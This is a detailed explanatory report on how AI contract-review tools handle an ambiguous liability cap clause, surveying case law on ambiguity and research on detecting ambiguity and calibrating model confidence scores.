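The lawyer should get Schedule 3 before spending an hour on the ambiguity, because if the schedule removes the cap for data breaches, the meaning of "the preceding year" makes no difference to this claim.

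### What each reading of clause 12 is worth

The customer paid £100,000 when the agreement began on 1 July 2025 and £300,000 a year later. Suppose it then cuts its number of users and pays £200,000 on 1 July 2027. The data breach happened on 1 June 2026, which adds a fourth plausible reading, the 12 months before the breach. The cap then depends on the reading and on when the customer claims:

| Reading of "the preceding year" | Claim on 1 October 2026 | Claim on 1 February 2027 | Claim on 1 August 2027 |
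|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the claim | £300,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| 12 months before the breach | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Last calendar year | £100,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Last full contract year | £100,000 | £100,000 | £300,000 |

Three of the readings give the same result for the October claim, but on the calendar-year reading the customer could triple the cap by waiting until January.

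Testing a reading on different facts can also weaken it. If the customer had claimed on 1 December 2025, the calendar-year reading would have produced a cap of zero, because the customer paid nothing in 2024. The contract-year reading would have had no full year to measure. Few customers would knowingly agree to either result, and a lawyer arguing for the reading based on the 12 months before the claim would point this out.

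### How courts treat ambiguity

A New York appeal court gave the usual American test in *Discovision Associates v Fuji Photo Film Co., Ltd*. A contract is ambiguous if it is "susceptible to more than one reasonable interpretation". The alternative reading must be reasonable because a party that stands to lose money can nearly always find another way to read a clause.

*Drax Energy Solutions Limited v Wipro Limited* (2023), a decision of the High Court of England and Wales, shows how much money can depend on the reading of an ambiguous clause. Wipro had agreed to supply software to Drax, an energy company. The contract capped Wipro's liability at 150% of the charges for the twelve months before "the claim first arose", using an estimate of a full year's charges for claims in the first year. The project failed, and Drax claimed about £31 million. Wipro said there was a single cap of about £11.5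 million. Drax said each of its four claims had a separate cap, which would have let it recover up to about £23 million.

The judge found arguments for both sides in the wording. "Total liability" suggested one cap, but the clause was "subject to" another clause with a £20 million limit, which made little sense if £11.5 million was already the most Drax could recover. He decided the language provided for a single cap and called Drax's reading "at least possible, though in my view wrong". He did not consider the clause ambiguous, but he left open whether having another possible reading is the same as being ambiguous.

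A tool that flagged only clauses meeting the judge's standard for ambiguity would have missed the clause behind an £11.5 million dispute. Review tools therefore need a lower threshold than courts do. A sensible one is whether a well-advised opponent might pay to argue the other reading.

Judges can also disagree with each other. In *Royal Devon v Atos*, another dispute over a failed IT system, the contract set one limit for claims arising in the first 12 months and, for later claims, a limit equal to the charges paid in the 12 months before the claim. The High Court read this as one cap and the Court of Appeal read it as two, according to *Contractual interpretation / limitation of liability* by the law firm RPC. The appeal judges chose the reading with, in one judge's words, "the least bizarre consequences". The December 2025 example is also an argument from consequences.

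Lawyers traditionally distinguish patent ambiguity, which is visible in the document, from latent ambiguity, which appears only when someone applies the words to the facts. The ambiguity in "the preceding year" is patent. In the classic latent case, *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the contract was for cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship Peerless, but two ships of that name were sailing from there months apart. The supply agreement would have the same problem if it licensed "the Reporting Module" and the supplier sold two products with that name, and a tool given only the contract could not detect it.

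Evidence from outside the contract can reveal an ambiguity or resolve one, and legal systems differ on when a judge may use it. Suppose the supplier emailed during the negotiations that the cap meant "the last 12 months' fees". In New York, the judge first decides from the contract whether the clause is ambiguous, and normally considers the email only if it is. In California, a court must take a preliminary look at the outside evidence before calling a contract unambiguous, as a New York court applying California law explained in *Greenfield v. Philles Records Inc*. In *Brown v. Goldstein*, a dispute over a band's royalties, the trial judge ruled for the publisher, but a California appeal court relied partly on such evidence to find the musicians' reading reasonable.

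An English court considers the background both parties knew when they signed, such as the customer's plan to add users, even if the clause looks clear. But it disregards evidence of what either party privately intended. It would normally exclude the supplier's email as a guide to meaning even if the clause were ambiguous, a rule the House of Lords confirmed in *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009). A tool that has read only the contract can fairly call a clause clear on its face under New York law, but that conclusion is provisional under California law.

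Outside evidence doesn't always resolve an ambiguity. In *Chiusano v Chiusano*, a separating couple had written "MERC seat" into their agreement by hand. The husband said it covered only the right to trade on the floor of a commodities exchange, while the trial judge held that it also included the exchange's stock. The New York appeal court found the term ambiguous and the outside evidence insufficient to settle its meaning.

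If the usual methods of interpretation leave real doubt about a clause that limits liability, such as clause 12, an English court may prefer the reading that restricts the injured party's rights less. For the October 2026 claim, that would favour the £300,000 cap. But this rule is a last resort, so a tool should not treat it as a presumption.

### Why a model settles on one reading

A language model asked about clause 12 will probably choose one meaning and explain it fluently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse", in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations and bypasses the discussion people would normally have about it. The paper attributes this to training that rewards a single confident answer and penalises hedging, and to products that require a label such as "compliant" or "not compliant".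 Chat interfaces add to the problem because they are built around one question and one answer.

Their legal example is *Snell*, an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The model's answer was that the installation could be landscaping, but other prompts produced the opposite answer, and both answers came with tidy explanations. A judge choosing between meanings has to publish reasons that others can criticise or challenge on appeal.

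Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick an interpretation to be useful. They worry mostly about public concepts such as "hate speech", where they think an open meaning can be valuable. A customer gains little from leaving "the preceding year" open in a contract, except perhaps a quicker signature. The danger in contract review is more practical, because a tool that silently chooses a reading before signature hides the ambiguity when it is easiest to fix.

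The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often collapse happens. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) provide some measurements in *Why Don't You Know?*, though on general-knowledge questions. They wrote 539 sets of three questions. In each set, one question had a single correct answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They put these questions to five models, including GPT-4.1, and tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty.

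The models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked an interpretation and answered confidently, and their measured uncertainty was lower on the ambiguous questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong. Many uncertainty measures work by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If the tool chooses "the 12 months before the claim" ten times out of ten, such a measure will indicate near certainty, even though competent lawyers might disagree about the clause.

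Goloburda and colleagues scored each measure by how well it separated good answers from bad ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The best measure on clear questions scored 0.644. Its score fell to 0.427 when they mixed in the ambiguous questions and counted a request for clarification as the right response. Questions with several right answers caused the opposite problem, because good answers can look uncertain when they vary. For example, "Name one risk in this agreement" may produce a different valid answer each time.

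The study did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and may detect more ambiguity. For two of the five models tested, the model's stated confidence worked better on the ambiguous mix than any other measure. Even so, a numerical confidence score alone is a poor way to find ambiguous clauses.

Disagreement between repeated answers is more useful if the tool examines what they disagree about. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes using a second model to read the answers and judge whether the question was ambiguous or the first model lacked knowledge. When the researchers clarified the questions labelled ambiguous, uncertainty fell sharply. A contract tool could do the same by specifying "the 12 months before the claim" and asking again. If the answers now agree, the wording probably caused the disagreement.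 This method can't help when the tool picks the same reading every time, because there is no disagreement to examine.

### Asking the model directly

The easiest way to look for ambiguity is to ask the model whether a clause is ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested this on software requirements, where vague wording, as in contracts, can lead people to build or do the wrong thing. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, labeled most requirements ambiguous, but about half of those were clear. They also had trouble finding the ambiguous words and resolving the ambiguity.

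Newer models with better instructions seem to do much better. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models on business problems with planted ambiguities. The models received a list of ambiguity types with examples. For two of the types, imprecise definitions and inconsistent information, every model had an F1 score above 0.93. But each problem contained exactly three ambiguities and the models had to name exactly three, which prevented them from flagging everything. A tool reviewing a real contract isn't told how many ambiguities to find.

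The largest test on contracts is CLAUSE, which Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Better Call CLAUSE*. They used a model to plant flaws in contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. The flaws were ambiguities, omissions, inconsistent terminology, structural faults such as broken cross-references, and contradictions. Some conflicted with another part of the contract and others with the law. Three language-technology researchers checked a quarter of the planted flaws and accepted 98.58% of those as meaningful.

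In the simplest task, a model had to answer yes or no to whether a contract contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for about 92% of the CUAD contracts with planted ambiguities, but its precision was only 49% and its overall accuracy 48%. Those figures imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the contracts without a planted flaw, so its answer carried almost no information. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a little more selective, flagging about 80% of the altered contracts and 74% of the others.

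Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because the originals were real commercial contracts, and Royal Devon and Drax show that real contracts contain disputed wording that nobody planted. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, and the people who checked the flaws were not lawyers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current tool would perform, but they are a good reason to ask any vendor how often its ambiguity detector flags clauses that lawyers consider clear.

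Roy Choudhury and colleagues also asked the models to explain the flaws they found. On a scale of 0 to 5, the explanations scored about 4 for clarity but only about 2 for completeness. Showing a model one example made it miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms. A lawyer who gets a clear explanation for every clause will soon ignore the explanations, including the one for clause 12.

### Testing rival readings on concrete facts

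DELTA, a method that Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tests how people apply a text instead of asking whether it looks vague. It takes a rule, a set of concrete cases and a group of raters. Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the rule permit this, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who thinks it permits the case counts as 1, one who thinks it prohibits the case counts as 0, and one who answers no to both counts as a half. If *m* is the average across raters, the disagreement on that case is:

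> 4 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

This gives 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The DELTA score is the average over all the cases.

Suppose ten lawyers consider whether clause 12 lets the customer recover a £250,000 loss in full on 1 October 2026. If seven say yes and three say no, the disagreement score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.84. All ten would agree that an £80,000 loss is recoverable, so that case scores 0 and the average across the two cases is 0.42. The result depends on which cases are tested. If every case involved a loss of less than £100,000, clause 12 would score 0 despite its ambiguity.

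The score can also reach 1 if none of the raters can tell what the rule requires, so that each counts as a half. Dong and colleagues show that each disagreement score splits exactly into two parts, one for indecision within raters and one for differences between them. A contract tool could use this split. If lawyers confidently disagree, the clause probably has competing readings, but if none of them can answer, the contract may not address the question or Schedule 3 may be missing.

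Recruiting a panel for every clause would be too expensive, so Dong and colleagues built an automated version. For pairs of rival rules, GPT-5 generates cases that satisfy one rule but break the other. It also creates simulated raters with opposing interests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers for each. With 60 cases and 30 raters, this produces 1,800 sets of answers per rule, although smaller samples gave similar rankings. For contracts, it would make sense to reserve this method for a few clauses with a lot of money at stake.

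To see whether the simulated raters behaved like real ones, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies and collected 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy. The automated scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. Direct ratings did much worse. A model's own ratings of each policy's ambiguity correlated only weakly with the human scores, and its estimates of how much people would disagree also did poorly.

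Direct ratings did even worse on a set of 20 policies that Dong and colleagues designed to be deceptive. Ten sounded vague but were meant to produce agreement among raters, and the rest sounded decisive but were meant to divide them. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while both kinds of direct rating put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The researchers built this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings and did not try to build one that would fool DELTA, so it is weak evidence of how often direct ratings fail on ordinary text. Still, "the fees paid in the preceding year" sounds precise enough that a direct rating could easily label it clear.

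Direct ratings may work better with a checklist written for the subject. Dong and colleagues cite Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal (2026), who had a model score prediction-market contracts, which are bets on future events, against a clarity checklist. In pairs where only one contract later led to a dispute, the scores identified it about 75% of the time. For liability caps, a checklist might include whether the period has a start date, whether the cap applies to each claim or to all claims combined, and what happens in the first year.

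DELTA has not been tested on commercial contracts, where disagreement about a clause may not mean that the clause is ambiguous. A supplier's lawyer and a customer's lawyer may disagree simply because their clients' interests conflict, and a court won't treat every self-interested reading as reasonable. DELTA scores are also relative. They can show that one draft of clause 12 is more ambiguous than another when both are scored on the same cases, but a score of 0.42 can't show that a draft is too ambiguous to sign.

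Its most useful idea for contract review needs no score. The tool can write out two or three rival readings, apply each to a dated claim and show the lawyer the resulting sums, as in the table for clause 12. If the sums are the same in every realistic case, the lawyer can leave the ambiguity for later. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a check from content moderation that takes less work: reword a rule several ways, apply every version and send a case to a person when the results conflict. Used on a playbook, this check would find rules that need rewriting as well as contracts that need a closer look.

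### Using disagreement among lawyers

The most direct evidence that a clause can be read in two ways is that competent lawyers read it differently. A firm building a test set could ask three lawyers to read each clause separately and record every answer before they discuss it. Keeping only the majority answer would erase the disagreement that the tool needs to learn about. It would also wrongly count the minority reading as an error when the tool chose it. This may have happened with some of the disputed answers in ContractNLI.

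The wording of a question about ambiguity can bias the answer. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani (2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about disputed statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly influenced their answers when they were asked whether a text was ambiguous, but not when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree on its meaning. A lawyer who has spent a week negotiating for the customer may have a similar bias about clause 12, so it is better to ask what the other side's lawyer could reasonably argue. But a similar change of wording did little to help the models in the DELTA study.

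Some disagreement comes from missing context. Chen and Zhang (2023), discussed by Dong and colleagues, found that giving people more context reduced their individual uncertainty, while discussion reduced disagreement between them. Using one remedy for both tended to reduce one problem but worsen the other. Before recording a disagreement over data breaches as an ambiguity, a firm should therefore check that every lawyer had Schedule 3.

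Lawyers' time is too expensive to have three colleagues read every contract. It is better to have them read a few hundred clauses, especially caps, indemnities and termination rights, and use their readings to test the automated methods. Agreement among the three doesn't prove that a clause is clear, since they may share the same training and habits.

### When the tool reports that a clause is missing

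"There is no assignment clause" is a claim about the whole contract, and it can be wrong. In the CUAD test by Liu and colleagues, the commercial models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered "no related clause" for 7%, 2.5% and 1.1% of the clauses that existed, respectively. The worst open model, a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, did so for 31%.

A lawyer reading a report needs a slightly different figure, the share of "no related clause" answers that are wrong. A rough estimate from the published scores is about 4% for GPT-4.1, 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% for the compressed Qwen model. These shares are lower because most CUAD questions have no matching clause. In a contract where the clause is nearly always present, such as a cap in a software supply agreement, a report that it is missing deserves much more suspicion.

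Gemini's low rate came with many false positives. By the same estimate, it returned a clause for nearly half of the questions that had none, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4.1. The small model Gemma 3 4B had a rate of zero, but its overall F1 score was only 0.188 because it hardly ever reported that a clause was missing.

Most of the Qwen versions wrongly reported clauses as missing less often when they reasoned before answering. In the standard Qwen3 8B, the rate fell from about 25% to 11%. But reasoning also lowered the F1 score of most versions.

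Average scores hide poor results on the clauses that matter most. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 score of around 0.9 for governing law, but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. The uncapped liability category includes clauses that remove a cap for one type of breach, as Schedule 3 might. Even if somebody uploads the schedule and the tool reports that nothing in it lifts the cap for data breaches, a lawyer would still need to read the schedule.

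## Measuring how confident the tool should be

A percentage beside each finding can show a lawyer how likely the finding is to be right, which requires calibration. It can also show which findings to check first, which requires discrimination, meaning that right findings get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers. A tool can have either property without the other, and on contract questions most scoring methods have done poorly on at least one.

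### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose lawyers check all 300 findings a tool made on a batch of agreements. The tool gave 200 of the findings 95% confidence, and 170 of those (85%) were right. It gave the other 100 findings 70% confidence, and 70 were right.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the findings into groups by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

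> (200/300) × |0.95 − 0.85| + (100/300) × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.067

The tool's confidence is off by an average of 6.7 percentage points. The entire gap comes from the 95% group, which a busy lawyer is most likely to leave unchecked. A lawyer who skipped that group would expect to miss 10 errors but would miss 30.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right finding counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A wrong finding at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the total before averaging, while a right one adds 0.0025, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. This batch scores 0.162, compared with 0.25 for a tool that assigned 50% confidence to every finding.

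AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This tool gets only 0.60, because half of its 60 errors are in the 95% group.

A second tool could make the same 300 findings and give every one 80% confidence. Since 240 of the 300 are right, its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score is 0.160, slightly better than the first tool's. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores can't help a lawyer choose which findings to check. A lawyer with time to check 100 findings would catch about 20 errors by picking at random, but 30 by checking the first tool's 70% group.

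Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give a similar example but consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because AUROC ignores what the confidence scores mean. That preference is reasonable for software that acts by itself when its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. For a lawyer who can check only some of the findings, discrimination (how well the scores separate correct findings from wrong ones) matters more. Calibration becomes important when the lawyer wants to estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked findings.

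A buyer will probably have to ask for both. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The word "calibration" can also mislead. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it for what most researchers call discrimination.

### Probabilities of the answer's words

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If the answer is a label such as "not mentioned", the tool can record the probability the model gave to that label. This takes almost no extra computation, but the developer must disclose the probabilities, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not. Training a raw model to be a chat assistant can also make these probabilities less reliable. The same paper cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-4,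 whose calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after that training.

The results on contracts are poor. *Breaking Bureaucracy* used the ContractNLI agreements to test whether ten open models gave their labels a higher probability when the labels were right. Each model wrote a short explanation before its label. The researchers ran separate tests for statements that the agreement supported, contradicted or did not mention, and repeated each test with three random seeds. Only two models, the small Gemma-4 E2B and E4B, passed every time. Four others passed consistently for some kinds of statement. The remaining four, including Gemma-4 26B, the most accurate of the ten, did not pass consistently for any kind.

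E4B often reports terms that aren't in the contract, but it tended to give those wrong labels a lower probability, so the signal was useful there. Its results correspond to an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89 on statements the agreement did not mention, compared with about 0.65 on statements the agreement supported. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers grouped the statements by their correct answers, which a tool in use wouldn't have.

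One plausible reason for the failures is that the model writes its explanation before the label. A model that has just written two sentences explaining why the agreement allows something will be nearly certain of the label that follows, so any doubt would show up in the probabilities of the explanation's words. Gemma-4 26B's results fit this account. On supported statements, the average probability across its whole response was higher when it was right, but the label's probability was not. For E2B, however, the whole-response average on the same kind of statement was higher when the model was wrong. A builder who wants to use word probabilities will have to test each model, and probably each way of reading the probabilities.

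### A percentage the model states

The easiest approach is to prompt the model to rate its own confidence. This can be used with any model, including those whose developers hide the word probabilities, but many models report very high confidence in almost every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

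Larger models can also be very confident when they are wrong. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a test on medical questions, GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 180 of its 237 wrong answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several others did worse than a simple baseline. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a vendor's switch to a stronger model could make its tool's stated confidence less reliable.

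*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) reports a calibration error of 0.298 for Llama-3.1 8B on the contract dataset ContractNLI, which means the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points. Llama-3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so the figure is more a warning about relying on stated confidence than an estimate for current tools.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, the study that also surveyed Indian law students, reports the most alarming figures on legal questions. Early in 2026, the study gave three consumer chatbots 60 short fact patterns about Indian contract law and asked for a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Wrong verdicts with a confidence score of 9 or 10 made up 6.7% of all cases for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI.

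Those percentages combine how often a chatbot was wrong with how confident it was when wrong. The counts separate the two. ChatGPT was highly confident, with a score of 9 or 10, in 4 of its 7 errors, Perplexity in 9 of 14, and Meta AI in all 19. A lawyer would also want to know what share of the high scores were wrong. The study doesn't include this figure, but it would be at least 7% for ChatGPT, 16% for Perplexity and 32% for Meta AI, even if every correct verdict also scored 9 or 10.

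The method inflates the problem somewhat. The prompt told each chatbot to answer as a senior jurist, equivalent to a Supreme Court judge, and to give a "definitive verdict". The researchers acknowledge that some of the confidence may be a response to that instruction. Ten of the cases were also meant as traps because they depended on a 2018 change in the law. In one, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, when the statute requires 30 days' notice. The study is good evidence that a confidence score of 9 out of 10 on a point of law deserves little trust, but none of its cases involved reading a contract, so it provides little evidence of how often a tool misreads a clause.

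### Agreement across repeated runs

A tool can also ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on ContractNLI in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. They took one statement from each of 93 agreements and asked each of four models about it twelve times, using four versions of the request three times each. One version showed only the chosen statement, one showed all 17 statements but asked only about the chosen one, and two asked for all 17 answers in different orders.

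The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that chooses from fixed options instead of writing text. The last column below follows from the published counts, which treat unusable responses as wrong:

| Model | Accuracy over all answers | Statements with 12 identical answers | Right when all 12 agreed | Accuracy on the other statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
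| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 76 of 93 | 92.1% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | 72 of 93 | 88.9% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.6% | 77 of 93 | 85.7% | 56% |
| Jev | 75.3% | 84 of 93 | 79.8% | 33% |

When a model's answers varied, they were right about half the time or less, so a tool should flag such a finding. Agreement was a much less reliable sign that the answers were right. Jev was the most consistent model, but its unanimous answers were correct less often than those of any other model. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 93 statements, and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings because the ContractNLI answer key contains disputed labels.

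Repeating a question can't expose a stable error because each run draws on the same learned patterns. Agreement between runs shows how consistent the model's answers are, but consistent answers can be wrong. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, statements that a model got wrong all twelve times accounted for 42% of Sonnet's errors and 74% of Jev's. Thirteen of Jev's 17 stable errors were on points the contract did not mention.

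Voting fails for the same reason. If a model had an 80% chance of being right on every statement and each run were independent, a majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But Zhang and colleagues found that taking the majority of three differently worded requests changed accuracy on the 93 statements by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points. None of the changes was distinguishable from zero, and three calls cost about three times as much as one. Voting corrected some answers where the model's responses varied, but it also overturned some that were right.

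Rewording the request is more informative than repeating it, at least for some models. On a separate set of 30 statements, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times it received an identical request about each statement, but was wrong on five statements. When the request was repeated unchanged, Sonnet was unanimous on 29 statements and right on 24 of them. When the request was reworded, it was unanimous on 23 and right on 22 of them. The difference is promising, but it rests on very few statements, and the other three models showed little or no such improvement.

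Jawad and Caragea go further by testing whether the model keeps its answer when challenged. If the model answers that the agreement supports a statement, their method repeats the question with a false claim added, such as that a reputable source gives a different label. The method lowers the confidence score if the model's answer changes or its certainty shifts a lot. On ContractNLI, this gave a calibration error of 0.040, compared with 0.298 for stated confidence and 0.238 for agreement across 15 runs.

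Much of that improvement probably comes from labelled examples. The method fits its correction to about 200 of them, while the stated percentages and the agreement scores were not fitted to any. On a different task, judging whether two tweets mean the same thing, ordinary corrections fitted to 200 examples cut the error from 0.135 to about 0.04, and the new method cut it to 0.025. On ContractNLI, the Brier score fell only to 0.226, not far below the 0.25 that a tool would get by always giving 50% as its confidence, because the scores were now well calibrated but still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

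### A second model's verdict

A tool can also give a second model the contract and the finding and ask whether the contract supports the finding, since checking a short claim looks easier than producing it. The little evidence from contracts is not encouraging. In the deferral test on non-disclosure agreements, the best second model flagged only 30% of the first model's errors.

Results on other documents vary a lot with the material. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) had Jev check claims against documents from eleven sources. Its accuracy, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally, averaged 78.6% but ranged from 60% to 91%. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.099 for Jev's probabilities on a similar task. Of the claims that Jev rated about 5% likely to be supported,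 29% were supported. Jev was also overconfident near the top of the scale and was wrong about ten claims that it called certain. Errors there would do the most damage in a contract review tool, because lawyers would accept those verdicts most readily.

The choice of checker probably matters, because a second model that has learned the same usual terms as the first may misread clause 12 the same way and confirm the mistake. Models with different weaknesses should make better pairs. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, Sonnet was right on 85% of the statements that the agreement did not mention and 66% of those it contradicted, while Jev scored 60% and 92% respectively. There were only 13 contradicted statements, so a firm should confirm this kind of difference before relying on it.

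If the same model has to produce a finding and rate confidence in it, the tool should present the finding to the model as someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

### Models that return a probability for each option

Jev belongs to a new kind of product. A tool sends it text and a question with fixed options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe released it to early users in September 2026 and says it trained the model to give calibrated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found Jev less accurate on ContractNLI than the seven hosted language models they tested (77.4%, against 82.4% for Sonnet), but it cost about a fiftieth as much as Sonnet per contract.

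Jev's probabilities are well calibrated on average. Deußer and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.028 across 22 sets of multiple-choice questions. The scores also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On a set of deliberately tricky reading questions, Jev's accuracy was 74% overall and 87% on the half it was most confident about.

Legal text was harder for Jev. When Deußer and colleagues asked it whether clauses in German consumer terms were void under German law, its calibration error was 0.264 and its AUROC was 0.784. Only 4.9% of the clauses were void, so a model could have a low calibration error without identifying any of them. The open model Qwen3.8-27B had a calibration error of just 0.070 on the same clauses, but it never gave any clause more than a 50% chance of being void. A tool that used 50% as its cut-off would therefore have flagged none of them.

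The wording of a question can also change the confidence a tool reports. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, gave Jev 1,000 invented problems whose exact probabilities they could calculate. In one, the true figure was 0.69, but Jev returned 0.84 when asked a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options. A tool that answers only above 90% would have declined with the first wording and answered with the second. Across the 1,000 problems, the change in wording reversed this decision 32.8% of the time. The problems were puzzles about counts and sensors, so the rate for contracts could be quite different. A builder should settle on one form of question before measuring confidence.

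Buyers should also check what a field called "confidence" contains. Jev returns one alongside its probabilities, calculated as:

> (number of options × highest probability − 1) ÷ (number of options − 1)

With three options and a highest probability of 60%, the "confidence" is 0.40. A tool that displayed this as "40% confident" would show the wrong number, even if the 60% were perfectly accurate.

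### Why calibration changes with the contract

*JEV versus LLMs* points out that calibration depends on the documents as well as the model. A vendor's calibration figure for one type of contract may therefore not hold for another. Even if the tool is equally accurate on both types, its confidence can be well calibrated for one and badly calibrated for the other.

Suppose a tool recognises 95% of the clauses that exist and correctly reports 95% of those that are missing. In a set like CUAD, where about 70% of the questions have no matching clause, 98% of its "no such clause" findings will be right. Suppose the same tool then checks software supply agreements for liability caps, which 95% of them have. Out of 1,000 agreements, it will correctly report about 48 missing caps and overlook about 48 that are there, so only half of its "no such clause" findings will be right. If it was calibrated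 on the first set to give those findings 98% confidence, that figure will be far too high for the second.

Difficulty can also shift. A firm might measure a tool on its own standard non-disclosure agreements, then use it on the other side's heavily negotiated drafts. Some evidence suggests that corrections still help after such a shift. Jawad and Caragea fitted their correction on easier tasks and applied it to harder ones, where it still improved on the uncorrected scores. But none of those tasks involved contracts, and corrected scores can be better than badly calibrated ones and still be unreliable.

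### Recalibrating on a firm's own contracts

Recalibration means correcting the tool's scores using findings that lawyers have already marked right or wrong. In the example with 300 findings, the simplest correction is to display 85% wherever the tool reports 95%. If a vendor's tool reports only "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, the firm can measure how often findings with each label are right and display that percentage instead.

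With finer scores, developers usually fit a curve. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, so it needs relatively few examples. Isotonic regression fits a stepped line that can take any shape as long as it never goes down, so it is more flexible but more likely to fit noise in a small sample. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, but it requires the model's raw scores, which many developers don't release.

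The number of labelled findings needed depends on how precise the result has to be. If the tool gets 170 out of 200 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 80% to 90%. With 50 findings, the margin doubles to about 10 points either way. Roughly 200 findings for each confidence group is therefore a sensible target, and Jawad and Caragea used about the same number of examples for each task.

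Showing that a group is safe to leave unchecked is harder. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets its confidence threshold with an exact statistical bound on the error rate, and a firm can use the same bound. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of a group's findings are wrong, the firm needs 59 checked findings with no errors, or 181 if four are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, it needs 299 with no errors.

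At the pace of the legal staff in the non-disclosure experiment, labelling 200 findings takes about 12 hours and labelling 1,000 takes 59. A large firm can spare this time, but it is harder to justify for a small one that sees a dozen supply agreements a year. The findings should also come from many contracts. A firm learns less from 200 findings across ten agreements than from 200 across a hundred, because one unusual document can cause several errors at once.

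The tool's own log of which findings lawyers accepted and which they changed can't replace the hours of labeling, because it counts every unnoticed error as a right answer. If 15% of findings are wrong and lawyers catch 28% of those, the log will show an error rate of about 4%. Recalibrating on it would raise the displayed confidence and give lawyers even less reason to check. Somebody has to label a random sample of findings without seeing the tool's confidence, preferably by reading the contract before looking at the finding.

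The tool's finding on clause 12 makes two separate claims, one in each sentence, and either could be right without the other. The firm should have the tool score them separately, because a single percentage for both would mean very little. The firm should also leave clauses that competent lawyers read differently out of the examples labeled right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that standard calibration measures treat ambiguity and lack of knowledge alike. Recalibrating on both together would blur a distinction that lawyers need.

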